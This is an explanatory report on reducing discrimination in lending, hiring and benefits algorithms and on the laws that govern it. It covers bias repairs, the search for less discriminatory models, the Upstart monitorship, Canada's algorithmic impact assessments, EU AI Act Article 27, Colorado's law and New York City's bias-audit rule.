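An organisation that finds a disparity can change the model, change how people use it, or stop using it. These options reduce accuracy by different amounts. Some require knowing which group a person belongs to, and a repair that treats applicants differently by race or sex may itself be unlawful.

| Where the change acts | Who needs data on group membership | Usual cost in accuracy |
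|---|---|---|
| Label or inputs | Testers, to see whether it worked | None if the new label or input is better; some if the developer drops a useful input |
| Training data | The developer, for people in the training data | A small overall loss from reweighting; often a gain from collecting more |
| Training objective | The developer, for people in the training data | Grows as the constraint gets stricter |
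| Separate thresholds for each group | The user, for every new applicant | A loss if the scores were already calibrated |
| How people use the output | Testers | None in the model, but often more work for staff |
| Withdrawal | Nobody | Depends on what replaces the system |

### Repairing a model

A better label can help a lot, as it did for the patients in Obermeyer's study. A better input can too. If the employer that rejected women with gaps in their work history asked for the reason for each gap, its model would advance more women and make better predictions, without using anyone's sex. Dropping an input, by contrast, removes information. The online lending company Upstart reports in *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* that removing variables made its models less accurate and hardly any fairer.

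Reweighting makes some training records count for more. In the earlier example with 950 people from one group and 50 from another, the program made an adjustment that gained 19 correct predictions in the larger group and lost 10 in the smaller. If the developer counts each record from the smaller group twice, the loss counts as 20, which exceeds the gain of 19, so the program doesn't make the adjustment. It then makes 9 fewer correct predictions per 1,000 people, which lowers accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Reweighting adds no information, so it won't help a lender judge people whose credit files are nearly empty.

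A developer can also build the disparity into what the program tries to minimise:

total penalty = prediction error + λ × gap between the groups' selection rates

When λ is zero, the program is trained only for accuracy. With a larger λ, training allows more errors in order to narrow the gap. Adversarial debiasing is a variant in which a second model is trained to predict each person's group from the first model's scores, and the first is penalised when those predictions are accurate. Upstart trains its main model for accuracy alone, then uses adversarial debiasing to train a separate model that adjusts the scores. A constrained model that can't use sex as an input may narrow the gap by giving higher scores for features that are more common on women's résumés. This also helps some men, but it doesn't help women whose résumés look like men's.

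The most direct repair is to set a separate threshold for each group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass, the employer lowers the women's threshold until 50 women pass. If the scores were calibrated, the additional women are less likely to do well than the men just below the men's threshold. In lending, a mistaken approval can also hurt the borrower. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024), in *Modernizing Fair Lending*, warn that reducing inequality in outcomes can widen differences in accuracy when lenders make noisy decisions about the most vulnerable borrowers.

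An employer can instead lower the threshold for everyone. In the earlier example with two bell curves, the ratio of women to men was 0.66 among the top 5% of applicants and 0.85 among the top half. Interviewing the top half would narrow the disparity without considering anyone's sex, but it would require ten times as many interviews. The employer could also withdraw the system, which would avoid its errors, but the people who take over the decisions may discriminate too.

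### Why equally accurate models can differ

Ten men and ten women apply for loans, and six in each group would repay. Two models each make four mistakes, so both are 80% accurate. The first wrongly approves two men and wrongly rejects two women, so it approves eight men and four women, an impact ratio of 0.5. The second wrongly approves one man and one woman and wrongly rejects one man and one woman, so it approves six of each, a ratio of 1.

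Developers can often build several models that are about equally accurate but make different predictions for the same people, which researchers call model multiplicity. Even a choice such as how to fill in missing values can change many individual predictions while barely affecting accuracy. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity almost always exists, but that developers are unlikely to find it unless they look.

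Black and colleagues conclude that the law should require companies to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives. At present, the person complaining usually has to produce the alternative, but a rejected applicant has neither the data nor the model. The company has both, and already compares many versions of the model to find the most accurate. An American appeals court put this burden on employers in *Robinson v. Lorillard*, soon after *Griggs* and before the Supreme Court described the three-step order that Congress later adopted. The argument about access is convincing. The claim that an alternative almost always exists matters less than it seems to, since the improvement may be tiny, and Black and colleagues accept that a large one is not guaranteed.

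There is also a mathematical limit on how far a disparity can be reduced without losing accuracy. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and 250 of the men and 150 of the women would do it well. A perfect model selects exactly those people, so its impact ratio is 0.6. Equalising the selection rates requires at least 100 mistakes, so no model with equal rates can be more than 90% accurate. But for any model that is less than 90% accurate, some set of decisions is at least as accurate and has no disparity. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) proves a general version of this result and argues that the limit rarely matters at realistic levels of accuracy. A company that says it must sacrifice accuracy to equalise selection rates is therefore usually wrong in principle, though it may be right in practice, because finding those equally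 accurate decisions could require knowing in advance who will do well.

### How much accuracy may be given up?

Suppose an employer tests three models on 500 men and 500 women. Each selects the same 100 men but a different number of women.

| Model | Women selected | Impact ratio | Correct predictions out of 1,000 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | 0.74 | 801 | 80.1% |
| B | 83 | 0.83 | 800 | 80.0% |
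| C | 91 | 0.91 | 792 | 79.2% |

An employer that will accept no loss of accuracy has to keep A, which fails the four-fifths rule. It can use B if it accepts a loss of 0.1 percentage points, and C if it accepts a loss of a full point. American law doesn't settle which tolerance is right. Some courts have required an alternative to be "equally effective", while the EEOC has suggested "comparably effective". *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three rules of thumb that lenders use. An alternative may qualify if its accuracy is within one or two points of the existing model's, falls within that model's confidence interval, or is higher than an earlier version's. If the employer's previous model was 79% accurate, C would meet all three.

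Many lenders tolerate much less loss of accuracy. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how American lenders test for discrimination. A few described training thousands of models and choosing the fairest within 1–2% of the best performance. Most relied on removing one input at a time and retraining, which several considered outdated for complex models. Some firms would accept no loss at all, and one interviewee had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy measure mattered. Another pointed out that a firm may let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, and asked why the same slip was unacceptable when it reduced a disparity. A firm that can't answer that question will have trouble arguing that avoiding the loss is a business necessity.

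Overall accuracy also counts every mistake equally, even when some cost much more than others. C selects 17 more women than A does, and 4 of those 17 would do well while 13 would not. If these were loans that earn $100 when repaid and lose $1,000 on default, the additional approvals would lose a net $12,600. Nine more wrongful rejections would reduce accuracy by the same amount but cost only $900 in missed earnings.

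For this reason, *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) accepts an alternative only if it wrongly rejects no larger a share of good borrowers, and wrongly approves no larger a share of bad ones, than the original model. Its method searches all linear models, which score people by adding up weighted inputs. It can either find one with a smaller disparity or prove that no linear model meets the conditions on that data. The proof would help an honest lender, but it doesn't rule out a better model of another type. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends searching across types of model as well as within one.

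### Will the improvement last?

If the employer chose B because it looked best out of 100 alternatives, some of its advantage is probably luck. On the next 1,000 applicants, its ratio might be 0.76 instead of 0.83. Amsterdam's reweighted welfare-fraud model similarly looked fairer in testing than in its live pilot.

Laufer and colleagues measured how well such gains carry over to new data. They retrained models on random resamples of a dataset, chose the one with the smallest disparity on one set of people from up to 100 candidates, and tested it on another set. On the Adult census data, the chosen random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) had a gap in selection rates about 1 percentage point smaller than the average retrained forest's, and it was slightly more useful by their measure. A logistic regression, a simpler model, narrowed the gap by 1.7 points but became less useful.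 On a much smaller dataset of German borrowers, where the gap was already small, they found no reduction distinguishable from chance.

Even on the Adult data, the chosen random forest had the smallest disparity on new people only 37% of the time. A company searching in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later proves less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues advise against punishing companies for this, but the proposal for a duty to search would let a court treat a rejected model as evidence against the company. The two positions are compatible if the court considers only the test results the company had when it chose its model.

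A complainant can exploit chance too. A rule that approves everyone who repaid in the lender's old records and everyone who has applied since would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no disparity on the new, but it would be useless. Laufer and colleagues conclude that measured results alone can't define a less discriminatory alternative. They would instead ask whether a model can *reasonably be expected* to be at least as accurate on future applicants, with a significantly smaller disparity. This is sensible, but judges would have to decide when a complicated model has merely memorised the data.

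### The Upstart dispute

Upstart's lending models use unusual data, including where applicants went to college. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, argued that this could penalise graduates of colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the findings, but reached an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the law firm Relman Colfax act as an independent monitor.

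The monitor found that Upstart approved Black applicants at less than 90% of the rate for white applicants. This was below the monitor's threshold for seeking alternatives, so it tried many combinations of inputs and settings. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) focuses on two of the resulting models. Its error figures use Upstart's confidential measure, which covers both default and early repayment.

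| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are correct, which makes any alternative look worse. The monitor calculated that the existing model's average error had a standard error of about 10 points, and it proposed accepting any fairer model within that range. This rule allowed Model 2 but not Model 4. But Upstart had already updated its system, so the monitor recommended using the method on future versions instead.

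The monitor also compared two simplified models on later loans. The fairer model's error was 8.9 points worse than the other's on loans from the training period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This suggests that the loss of accuracy can shrink on new data, as a gain in fairness can. The evidence is weak, though, because the monitor chose which inputs to remove using data that included the later loans.

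Upstart rejected the 10-point range. It tests the difference between two models directly, according to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). The two methods give different results for the employer's models A and C. A's accuracy would typically vary by about 1.3 points between samples of 1,000 applicants. C is only 0.9 points worse, so it passes the monitor's rule. But A and C disagree about just 17 applicants, and A is right about 13 of them. Chance would produce a split that uneven slightly less than one time in twenty, so a direct comparison shows that C is less accurate.

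Upstart has the better test of whether one model is less accurate than another, but the monitor, Relman Colfax, is asking whether the loss of accuracy matters in practice. A developer has usually tuned the existing model to do well on the chosen measure, so alternatives tend to do slightly worse. Relman Colfax warns that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely adopt an alternative, and that its testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart answered that it depends on investors who are very sensitive to accuracy.

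Under the monitor's rule, the acceptable range shrinks as the test data grows. With 100,000 applicants, A's accuracy would vary by only about 0.13 points, so C would fail even though its cost per applicant would be the same. A limit on lost profit or additional defaults, set before the search, would make more sense, but someone would still have to choose that limit.

Upstart and the monitor, Relman Colfax, never agreed. Upstart adopted the 90% threshold for starting a search and most of the monitor's other recommendations, but it planned to use adversarial debiasing to reduce a disparity only when the ratio fell below 80%, citing operational costs. Upstart says its approach can reduce disparities substantially, but Relman Colfax did not verify this.

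### Can the repair itself be discrimination?

In *Ricci*, New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because of the race of the high scorers, and the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment. An employer who chooses B over A because B selects more women could face a similar objection, since sex is the reason for the choice. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion treats pressure to even out results as a central flaw in disparate impact law.

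The reply is that choosing a model before using it treats no individual differently. The same formula scores everyone, and nobody has yet earned a result that the employer could take away, whereas New Haven's firefighters had already studied for the exam and taken it. *Ricci* supports this distinction, because the Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

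The reply works best for a new label or input that the organisation could defend without mentioning race or sex. For example, measuring illness directly is a better way to find sick patients, whatever their race. The reply is also strong for choosing among finished models and for lowering one threshold for everyone. It fails for separate thresholds, where a man and a woman with the same score can get different decisions. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. European and British law would generally treat separate thresholds as direct discrimination, with narrow exceptions for positive action.

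Reweighting and constrained training are harder cases. The finished model doesn't need an applicant's group as an input, but the developer used other people's group membership to train it. Many lenders avoid these methods for that reason, and some don't let model developers see any data on race. One engineer told Black and colleagues that developers at the engineer's firm might hear only that they had to change a model, not what the bias test had found. Other firms use group data only to choose among trained models, which one firm's lawyers accepted as sufficiently "arm's length".

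A developer who trains 10,000 models and keeps the one with the smallest racial gap has done much the same thing as a developer who makes reducing the gap part of the training objective. One lender limits how often its modellers can run a bias estimator, because enough runs would let them use racial data indirectly. Both methods should usually be lawful if the legal test is how a system treats each applicant, but both are at risk if the test is the developer's purpose. The Supreme Court has not ruled on either method.

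Withdrawing a tool can also be risky, depending on when it happens. An employer can stop using a tool for future applicants, but if it uses race as a reason to discard the scores of people it has already assessed, it is doing what New Haven did and needs the strong evidence of liability that *Ricci* requires. An audit showing a large disparity and a tested alternative that works equally well would together be much better evidence than New Haven had. Lenders outside the mortgage market would find a similar argument harder to make, since federal credit rules stopped recognising disparate impact in July 2026.

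## What does an algorithmic impact assessment involve?

An algorithmic impact assessment is done before an organisation begins to use a system, when it is much easier to change what the model is trained to predict or to drop the project. Canadian federal departments have had to complete one for most new decision-making systems since April 2020. The Canadian process is a good example to examine from start to finish because the questionnaire is public and departments must publish the results.

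### Scoring a benefits tool in Canada

Suppose a Canadian federal department wants software that reads applications for a disability benefit and recommends approval or refusal to an officer. A contractor would train it on officers' past decisions. The officer makes the final decision, but the department still needs an assessment because the Directive on Automated Decision-Making also covers software that only advises. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives as examples tools that recommend approving or denying benefits and software that filters résumés. The directive does not cover software that only does calculations or applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age.

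The department fills in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch. Many questions are about planned work the first time and completed work the second. Under the wording in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), the team first says whether it will check for inputs that could be proxies for protected characteristics, and later whether it has. The design-stage score can therefore be based largely on work the team has promised but not yet done.

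The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk in six areas. The table's last column has made-up scores for the benefits tool.

| Risk area | Examples of what the department has to answer | Maximum | Benefits tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Did it consider a process without automation? Does the programme serve disadvantaged groups? | 22 | 12 |
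| System | Who developed it? Can staff carry on without it if it fails? | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | Is it a trade secret, or hard to explain? Could any inputs be proxies? | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | What kind of decision does it support? | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | How long could the effects of a decision last, and are they reversible? Did the team compare results for different groups? | 52 | 30 |
| Data | Does the training data represent the clients? Does it contain biases? | 55 | 28 |
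| Raw impact score | | 169 | 95 |

The benefits tool has 95 of 169 points, or 56%. The department then answers 41 questions about mitigation, worth up to 77 points. They cover whom it consulted, how it tests data for bias, whether it keeps a record of every recommendation, and how clients can challenge a decision. A good mitigation score earns a discount:

- If the mitigation score is below 80% of the maximum, current score = raw impact score.
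- If it is 80% or more, current score = 0.85 × raw impact score.

The department needs 62 points, since 80% of 77 is 61.6. With 61, the benefits tool stays at 56%, which is Level III. One more point lowers its score to 0.85 × 95 = 80.75, or 48%, which is Level II. A single point can make this difference for any project with a raw score between 51% and about 59%.

The level determines what the department must do next. The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen senior officials' accountability and improve testing, among other things, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The table follows the draft in the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), so the final wording may differ in places.

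| | Level I (0–25%) | Level II (26–50%) | Level III (51–75%) | Level IV (76–100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Analysis of effects on different groups | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation | General, published | Also individual reasons for each refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Who decides | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
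| Who approves the system | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

With the extra point of mitigation, a less senior official can approve the benefits tool, and the directive no longer requires a human to make the decision. The department would still need a new assessment to switch the tool from advice to full automation. At every level, the department must have processes to test the data and model for unintended bias before launch and to monitor results afterwards, and it must tell clients how to challenge a decision. *SCITUS* (2026), a paper that fits an American risk framework to Canadian rules, describes Level IV as requiring an independent audit, but the official text requires expert review, and a contractor can be one of the experts.

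No score is high enough to rule out a system. Another weakness is the instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option when an answer is unknown. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but on risk questions a department that hasn't found out how badly a wrong decision would hurt people gets a lower risk score than one that reports a serious effect.

In practice too, a few points can change which requirements apply to a tool. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps manage employment insurance work, completed on an older form, give a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. This put the tool in Level I, so under the rules at the time it needed no expert review and no notice to clients. If the maximum was 126 points, as in one older version of the form, the score was 24%, and three more points would have put the tool in Level II.

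### What the published assessments cover

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions. It excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces and national security systems, although the government encourages departments to follow as much of the directive as they can for security systems. It also excludes systems from before April 2020 unless a department has significantly modified them. A Canada Revenue Agency model that picks tax returns for investigation could therefore affect far more people than the benefits tool and need no assessment.

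Departments were slow to start. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a Globe and Mail report that only one assessment had been submitted, by the Treasury Board itself. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* later counted 18 published assessments. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, counted 22 by August 2024, nearly half of them concerning the immigration department. These totals look low for a government of this size, but nobody can tell how many departments broke the rule without a list of the systems that needed an assessment.

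The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that assessments improve when people from several disciplines complete them. This is plausible, because a privacy lawyer and someone who handles claims will notice different problems. But the finding is based on so few forms that it is closer to an informed impression than a measurement.

In the government's own review, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies also identify challenges, including the directive's scope, its peer review and the timing of publication. Departments have to publish the version of the assessment they complete shortly before launch, so someone who thinks the benefits tool is a bad idea may first hear of it after the contractor has built it.

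The wide definition of a decision-making system is a strength. Veterans Affairs Canada has software that summarises the medical and service records in veterans' disability claims. The department stresses that staff make every decision, but it still had to assess the tool, and published its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) in February. If a summary leaves out an important diagnosis, a veteran may lose a benefit even though staff made the decision.

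### Article 27 of the EU's AI Act

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system will affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. The duty falls on the organisation using the system, not its developer. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as water supply, are exempt. A private employer that screens job applicants is normally outside Article 27, even though the Act classes hiring software as high-risk.

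The assessment has to describe:

1. the process in which the organisation will use the system, and its purpose;
2. how long and how often it will use the system;
3. the kinds of people and groups the system is likely to affect;
4. the specific risks of harm to them;
5. how people will oversee the system;
6. what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

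The organisation then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act, using a template that the EU's AI Office has to produce. It doesn't need the authority's approval. It can reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case or rely on one by the developer, but must update anything out of date.

A European agency with a similar benefits tool would usually need a data protection impact assessment as well. The Article 27 assessment complements it, so the agency doesn't have to repeat work. Data protection law is more demanding on whether to go ahead at all. It requires the agency to assess whether its use of personal data is necessary and proportionate, and to consult the data protection authority if it can't bring a high risk down. Article 27's six headings include no such test, and the agency only has to notify the regulator.

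Nobody has to comply with Article 27 yet. The duty was to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament voted in June to postpone the high-risk rules (Matheson, *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act*, 2026), and national governments agreed on 29 June. The new date for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring is 2 December 2027, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

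The main reason was that guidance and other tools for compliance were not ready. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) explains that organisations would otherwise have faced significant uncertainty about how to comply. One unfinished document is prEN 18283, a draft European standard on managing bias in AI systems. Once standards bodies finish it and the European Commission formally recognises it, developers who follow it can presume that they meet the parts of the Act it covers.

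That is a good reason to give developers more time but a weaker one to postpone Article 27, because a benefits agency doesn't need a technical standard to write down whom its software will affect and how they can complain. The standard would help the agency only indirectly, through better information from the developer. The postponement makes people subject to these systems wait another 16 months for the protection.

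### Colorado's change of mind

In May 2024 Colorado passed a law that would have made impact assessments compulsory for many private companies. It covered AI that played a substantial part in important decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and education. Developers and users of these systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful disparate impact. Most users also had to assess each system at least once a year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification. Each assessment had to set out the system's purpose, data, known limitations and risk of discrimination, and what the user had done about that risk. Users also had to tell people about the system, and give anyone who received an unfavourable decision the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human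 review where feasible. Courts would presume that a company that complied had taken reasonable care, unless the state attorney general showed otherwise.

Consumer and labour groups supported the law because people rarely know that an algorithm has assessed them or how it treated others. Unlike a rejected applicant, the company can look for a pattern across thousands of decisions. Technology companies and business groups replied that the definitions were vague and the paperwork expensive, particularly for start-ups. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill, but he worried about a patchwork of state laws and objected that the bill regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. He wrote that laws against discrimination usually focus on intentional conduct. This is at best an incomplete description of American law since *Griggs*, but the federal government later took a similar position.

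Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026. In May 2026, before it took effect, they repealed the duty of care and the annual assessments. The replacement, which starts in January 2027, still requires notice that a company is using such a system, an explanation of an unfavourable decision, and human review.

In the earlier example, an employer rejected anyone with a gap in their work history, and its model advanced 90 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women. The repeal removes the annual assessment, which should have uncovered that pattern. Under the new law, a rejected woman could learn that the gap counted against her and ask a person to review the decision. If she had taken time out to care for a child, the reviewer might well let her through. But she would not learn from the explanation that the rule excluded four times as many women as men, and this law would not require the employer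 to find out.

On the other hand, she could not have used the assessments herself. The company would have kept them unless the attorney general asked for them, and only the attorney general could enforce the law. The argument for the replacement is that it keeps the protections a rejected applicant can use and costs the employer less. But the 2024 law required both reviewing individual decisions and looking for patterns across all of them, which correct different mistakes.

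### What an assessment finds and a bias test misses

In a pilot in San José, California, city vehicles photographed the streets so that companies could train software to detect potholes and illegal dumping, as well as tents and vehicles in which people were living. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* describes the angry public reaction. A bias test could have checked whether the software recognised tents equally well in every neighbourhood. But critics objected to the city using cameras to look for homeless people at all, and greater accuracy would have made that worse.

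The Canadian benefits tool might have several kinds of problem.

| Problem | Would an assessment find it? | Would a bias test find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring more officers would clear the backlog just as well | Yes, if the team takes the question about alternatives seriously | No |
| Applicants have no practical way to appeal | Yes | No |
| Blind people can't complete the online application | Yes, if the team asks them or tests the form | No, because they never enter the data |
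| The tool recommends approval for 50% of men and 40% of women | Only if the assessment includes a test | Yes |
| Officers used to refuse too many people with mental illness, and the model copies them | Perhaps, if someone questions the training data | It could show a lower approval rate, but not whether the refusals were wrong |

In the fourth row, the department has to say whether it compared the system's performance for people of different sexes, ages, races and disabilities, whether it found differences, and whether they are justified. But the Canadian form doesn't prescribe a measure or a threshold, or require a selection rate. The department could write that it found a difference and considers it justified, without giving the numbers a reader would need to check.

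The hospital in Obermeyer's study might also have done well on this questionnaire. It could have truthfully reported that the algorithm left out race, that doctors had a say in admissions, and that the data came from its own patients. The questionnaire has no direct question about whether the predicted outcome is the one that matters. A careful reviewer might have questioned the use of cost to measure illness, but finding out how much sicker the Black patients were required medical records.

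### Who decides what counts as an impact?

The department that wants the benefits tool also judges how much harm it could do. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021) that this is a problem with the whole method, because assessors construct an "impact" when they choose what to count. Suppose a wrongly refused applicant falls behind on rent during a six-month appeal and has to move away from the relatives who look after her. The form would show this as a "moderate impact" on economic interests, and would leave out the harm to her relationship with her family unless someone thought to add it.

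The choice also affects the score. If the department rated enough impacts as moderate instead of high to remove 11 of the benefits tool's 30 impact points, the tool would be in Level II even without a discount for mitigation.

Any assessment has to sort harms into categories, and people can compare systems only if their assessments use the same ones. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, draw on impact assessments in other fields and treat who chooses the categories as a design question, which suggests that better rules could help. In Canada, expert reviewers offer some protection because they can challenge a department's ratings. But only projects in Levels II to IV need a review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, so a department that rates its project at Level I doesn't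 need one, even if a reviewer might have disputed that rating.

### Paperwork, consultation and publication

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst argues that regulators must rely on companies' knowledge of their own systems, which leaves companies a lot of discretion. He expects that lawyers who want to avoid liability and managers who want to launch on time will tend to use that discretion to produce a document that satisfies the rule but changes little. According to Research Money, the communications scholar Fenwick McKelvey raised a related worry about the Canadian form, which is that a questionnaire may be a weak evaluation tool.

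Selbst still supports assessments because even a half-hearted one leaves a record of what a company tested and decided, which regulators can learn from. Over time, the work may also create a group of people inside companies who know how to look for harm and expect to be listened to. The classroom study *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) offers a little evidence for this. Students played roles such as product manager and assessed imaginary AI systems, which changed how some of them saw the systems' risks and the responsibility of AI experts. But the students had no launch date to meet, so the study can't test Selbst's main worry.

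Utrecht University's Centre for Digital Humanities reports that Dutch government bodies applied a fundamental-rights assessment to 15 of their algorithms in 2023 and 2024. This shows that officials can assess real systems. However, the university's team designed the method and helped run the pilot, and officials using the form without that help might be less thorough.

The people a system affects seldom take part. A Canadian department has to say whether it consulted the clients who will be most affected, but it may answer no and give a reason. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that consults nobody can still score 67, or 87%, and get the full 15% deduction from its impact score. Departments reasonably reply that consultation is slow and that a few volunteers may not represent thousands of applicants. It is still possible, as in San José, where the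 city's privacy office was already working with researchers at Data & Society on an assessment process through which community organisations could respond to the pilot and influence its scope.

Outsiders can challenge an assessment only if they can read it. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) lists public access as one of ten components of an assessment process. Canada requires publication, but most organisations that assess their systems keep the results private. Companies worry about lawsuits, as they do with bias audits, and compulsory publication might lead them to write less frankly. The AI Act partly avoids this problem by requiring organisations to send the full assessment to a regulator and public bodies to put a summary in an EU database. Private banks and insurers don't have to publish a summary.

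## What happened when New York City made bias audits compulsory?

Few employers published an audit, and nobody can tell how many of the others broke the law. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 5 July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers must post the results on their websites, so researchers have been able to study which employers publish audits and what the audits contain.

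### What the law requires

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to assess people for jobs or promotions in the city. It doesn't apply to the vendors that build the tools, and most of those vendors are outside the city's jurisdiction. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them.

The law covers a tool only if it uses machine learning or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that under DCWP's rules, an employer must be doing one of three things:

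- relying on the tool's output alone;
- giving the output more weight than any other factor;
- using the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a recruiter's judgment.

Suppose two employers buy the same screening software. In deciding whom to interview, one gives the software's score 40% of the weight, and a work sample and a recruiter's rating 30% each. The other weights all three equally. Only the first employer needs an audit. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts. Those who knew how the law was drafted said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken this definition.

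A covered employer may use a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* in the Rules of the City of New York sets out the calculations. If the tool selects people, the auditor reports the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each of seven racial and ethnic groups, and each of the 14 combinations of sex and racial or ethnic group. If the tool only gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of each group that scores above the median.

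The auditor must also state how many people the calculations leave out because their sex or race is unknown, and may omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law doesn't require any figures for age or disability.

The employer then posts a summary of the results. It must also give candidates at least ten days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Candidates can ask for a different assessment, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't specify whether violations are counted by tool, job posting or applicant, and applicants can't sue under it.

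### No ratio counts as failing

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their tools' impact ratios but sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can still comply. The city's rules include a hypothetical tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", with 25% of Asian women and 75% of Hispanic men scoring above the median. That gives a ratio of 0.33, which the rules don't describe as a problem.

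The law's supporters expected publicity to pressure employers to reduce bias. Applicants could avoid employers with poor results, employers would want to protect their reputations, and federal officials might investigate. But the EEOC has since stopped pursuing complaints based only on unequal effects, so the threat of a federal investigation is now much weaker.

The law sets no pass mark, and there is a case for that, since an employer may have a good justification for using a tool with a low ratio. A more serious gap is that the law doesn't require an employer with a low ratio to explain it, show that the tool predicts job performance or look for an alternative.

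The scoring rate can also hide a disparity. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1. But the men's scores are more spread out, so the top 20 applicants are 15 men and 5 women. If the employer interviews only those 20, the ratio is 0.33. The scoring rate can exaggerate a disparity too. In the earlier example with two bell curves, the ratio at the median was 0.85, but an employer that rejected only the lowest-scoring 10% would have a ratio of about 0.96. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report disparities across the whole range of scores and explain which thresholds employers use.

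### A search of 391 employers

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested whether a determined job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers and their pages on LinkedIn and Indeed, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

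The students found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). They found both from only 11. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships, so it isn't representative of the city's employers. It also included employers that the researchers already knew had published audits, which probably raised the count. But the students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

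The 5% figure doesn't measure compliance, because an employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided its tool isn't covered, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning the public can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

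Even the published audits were hard to find. Employers put them in website footers, FAQs and drop-down menus, often among privacy notices and diversity statements. One employer added a long disclaimer to its audit, arguing that the law didn't cover its tool. Consumer Reports, which worked on the study, concludes in *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find or use this information.

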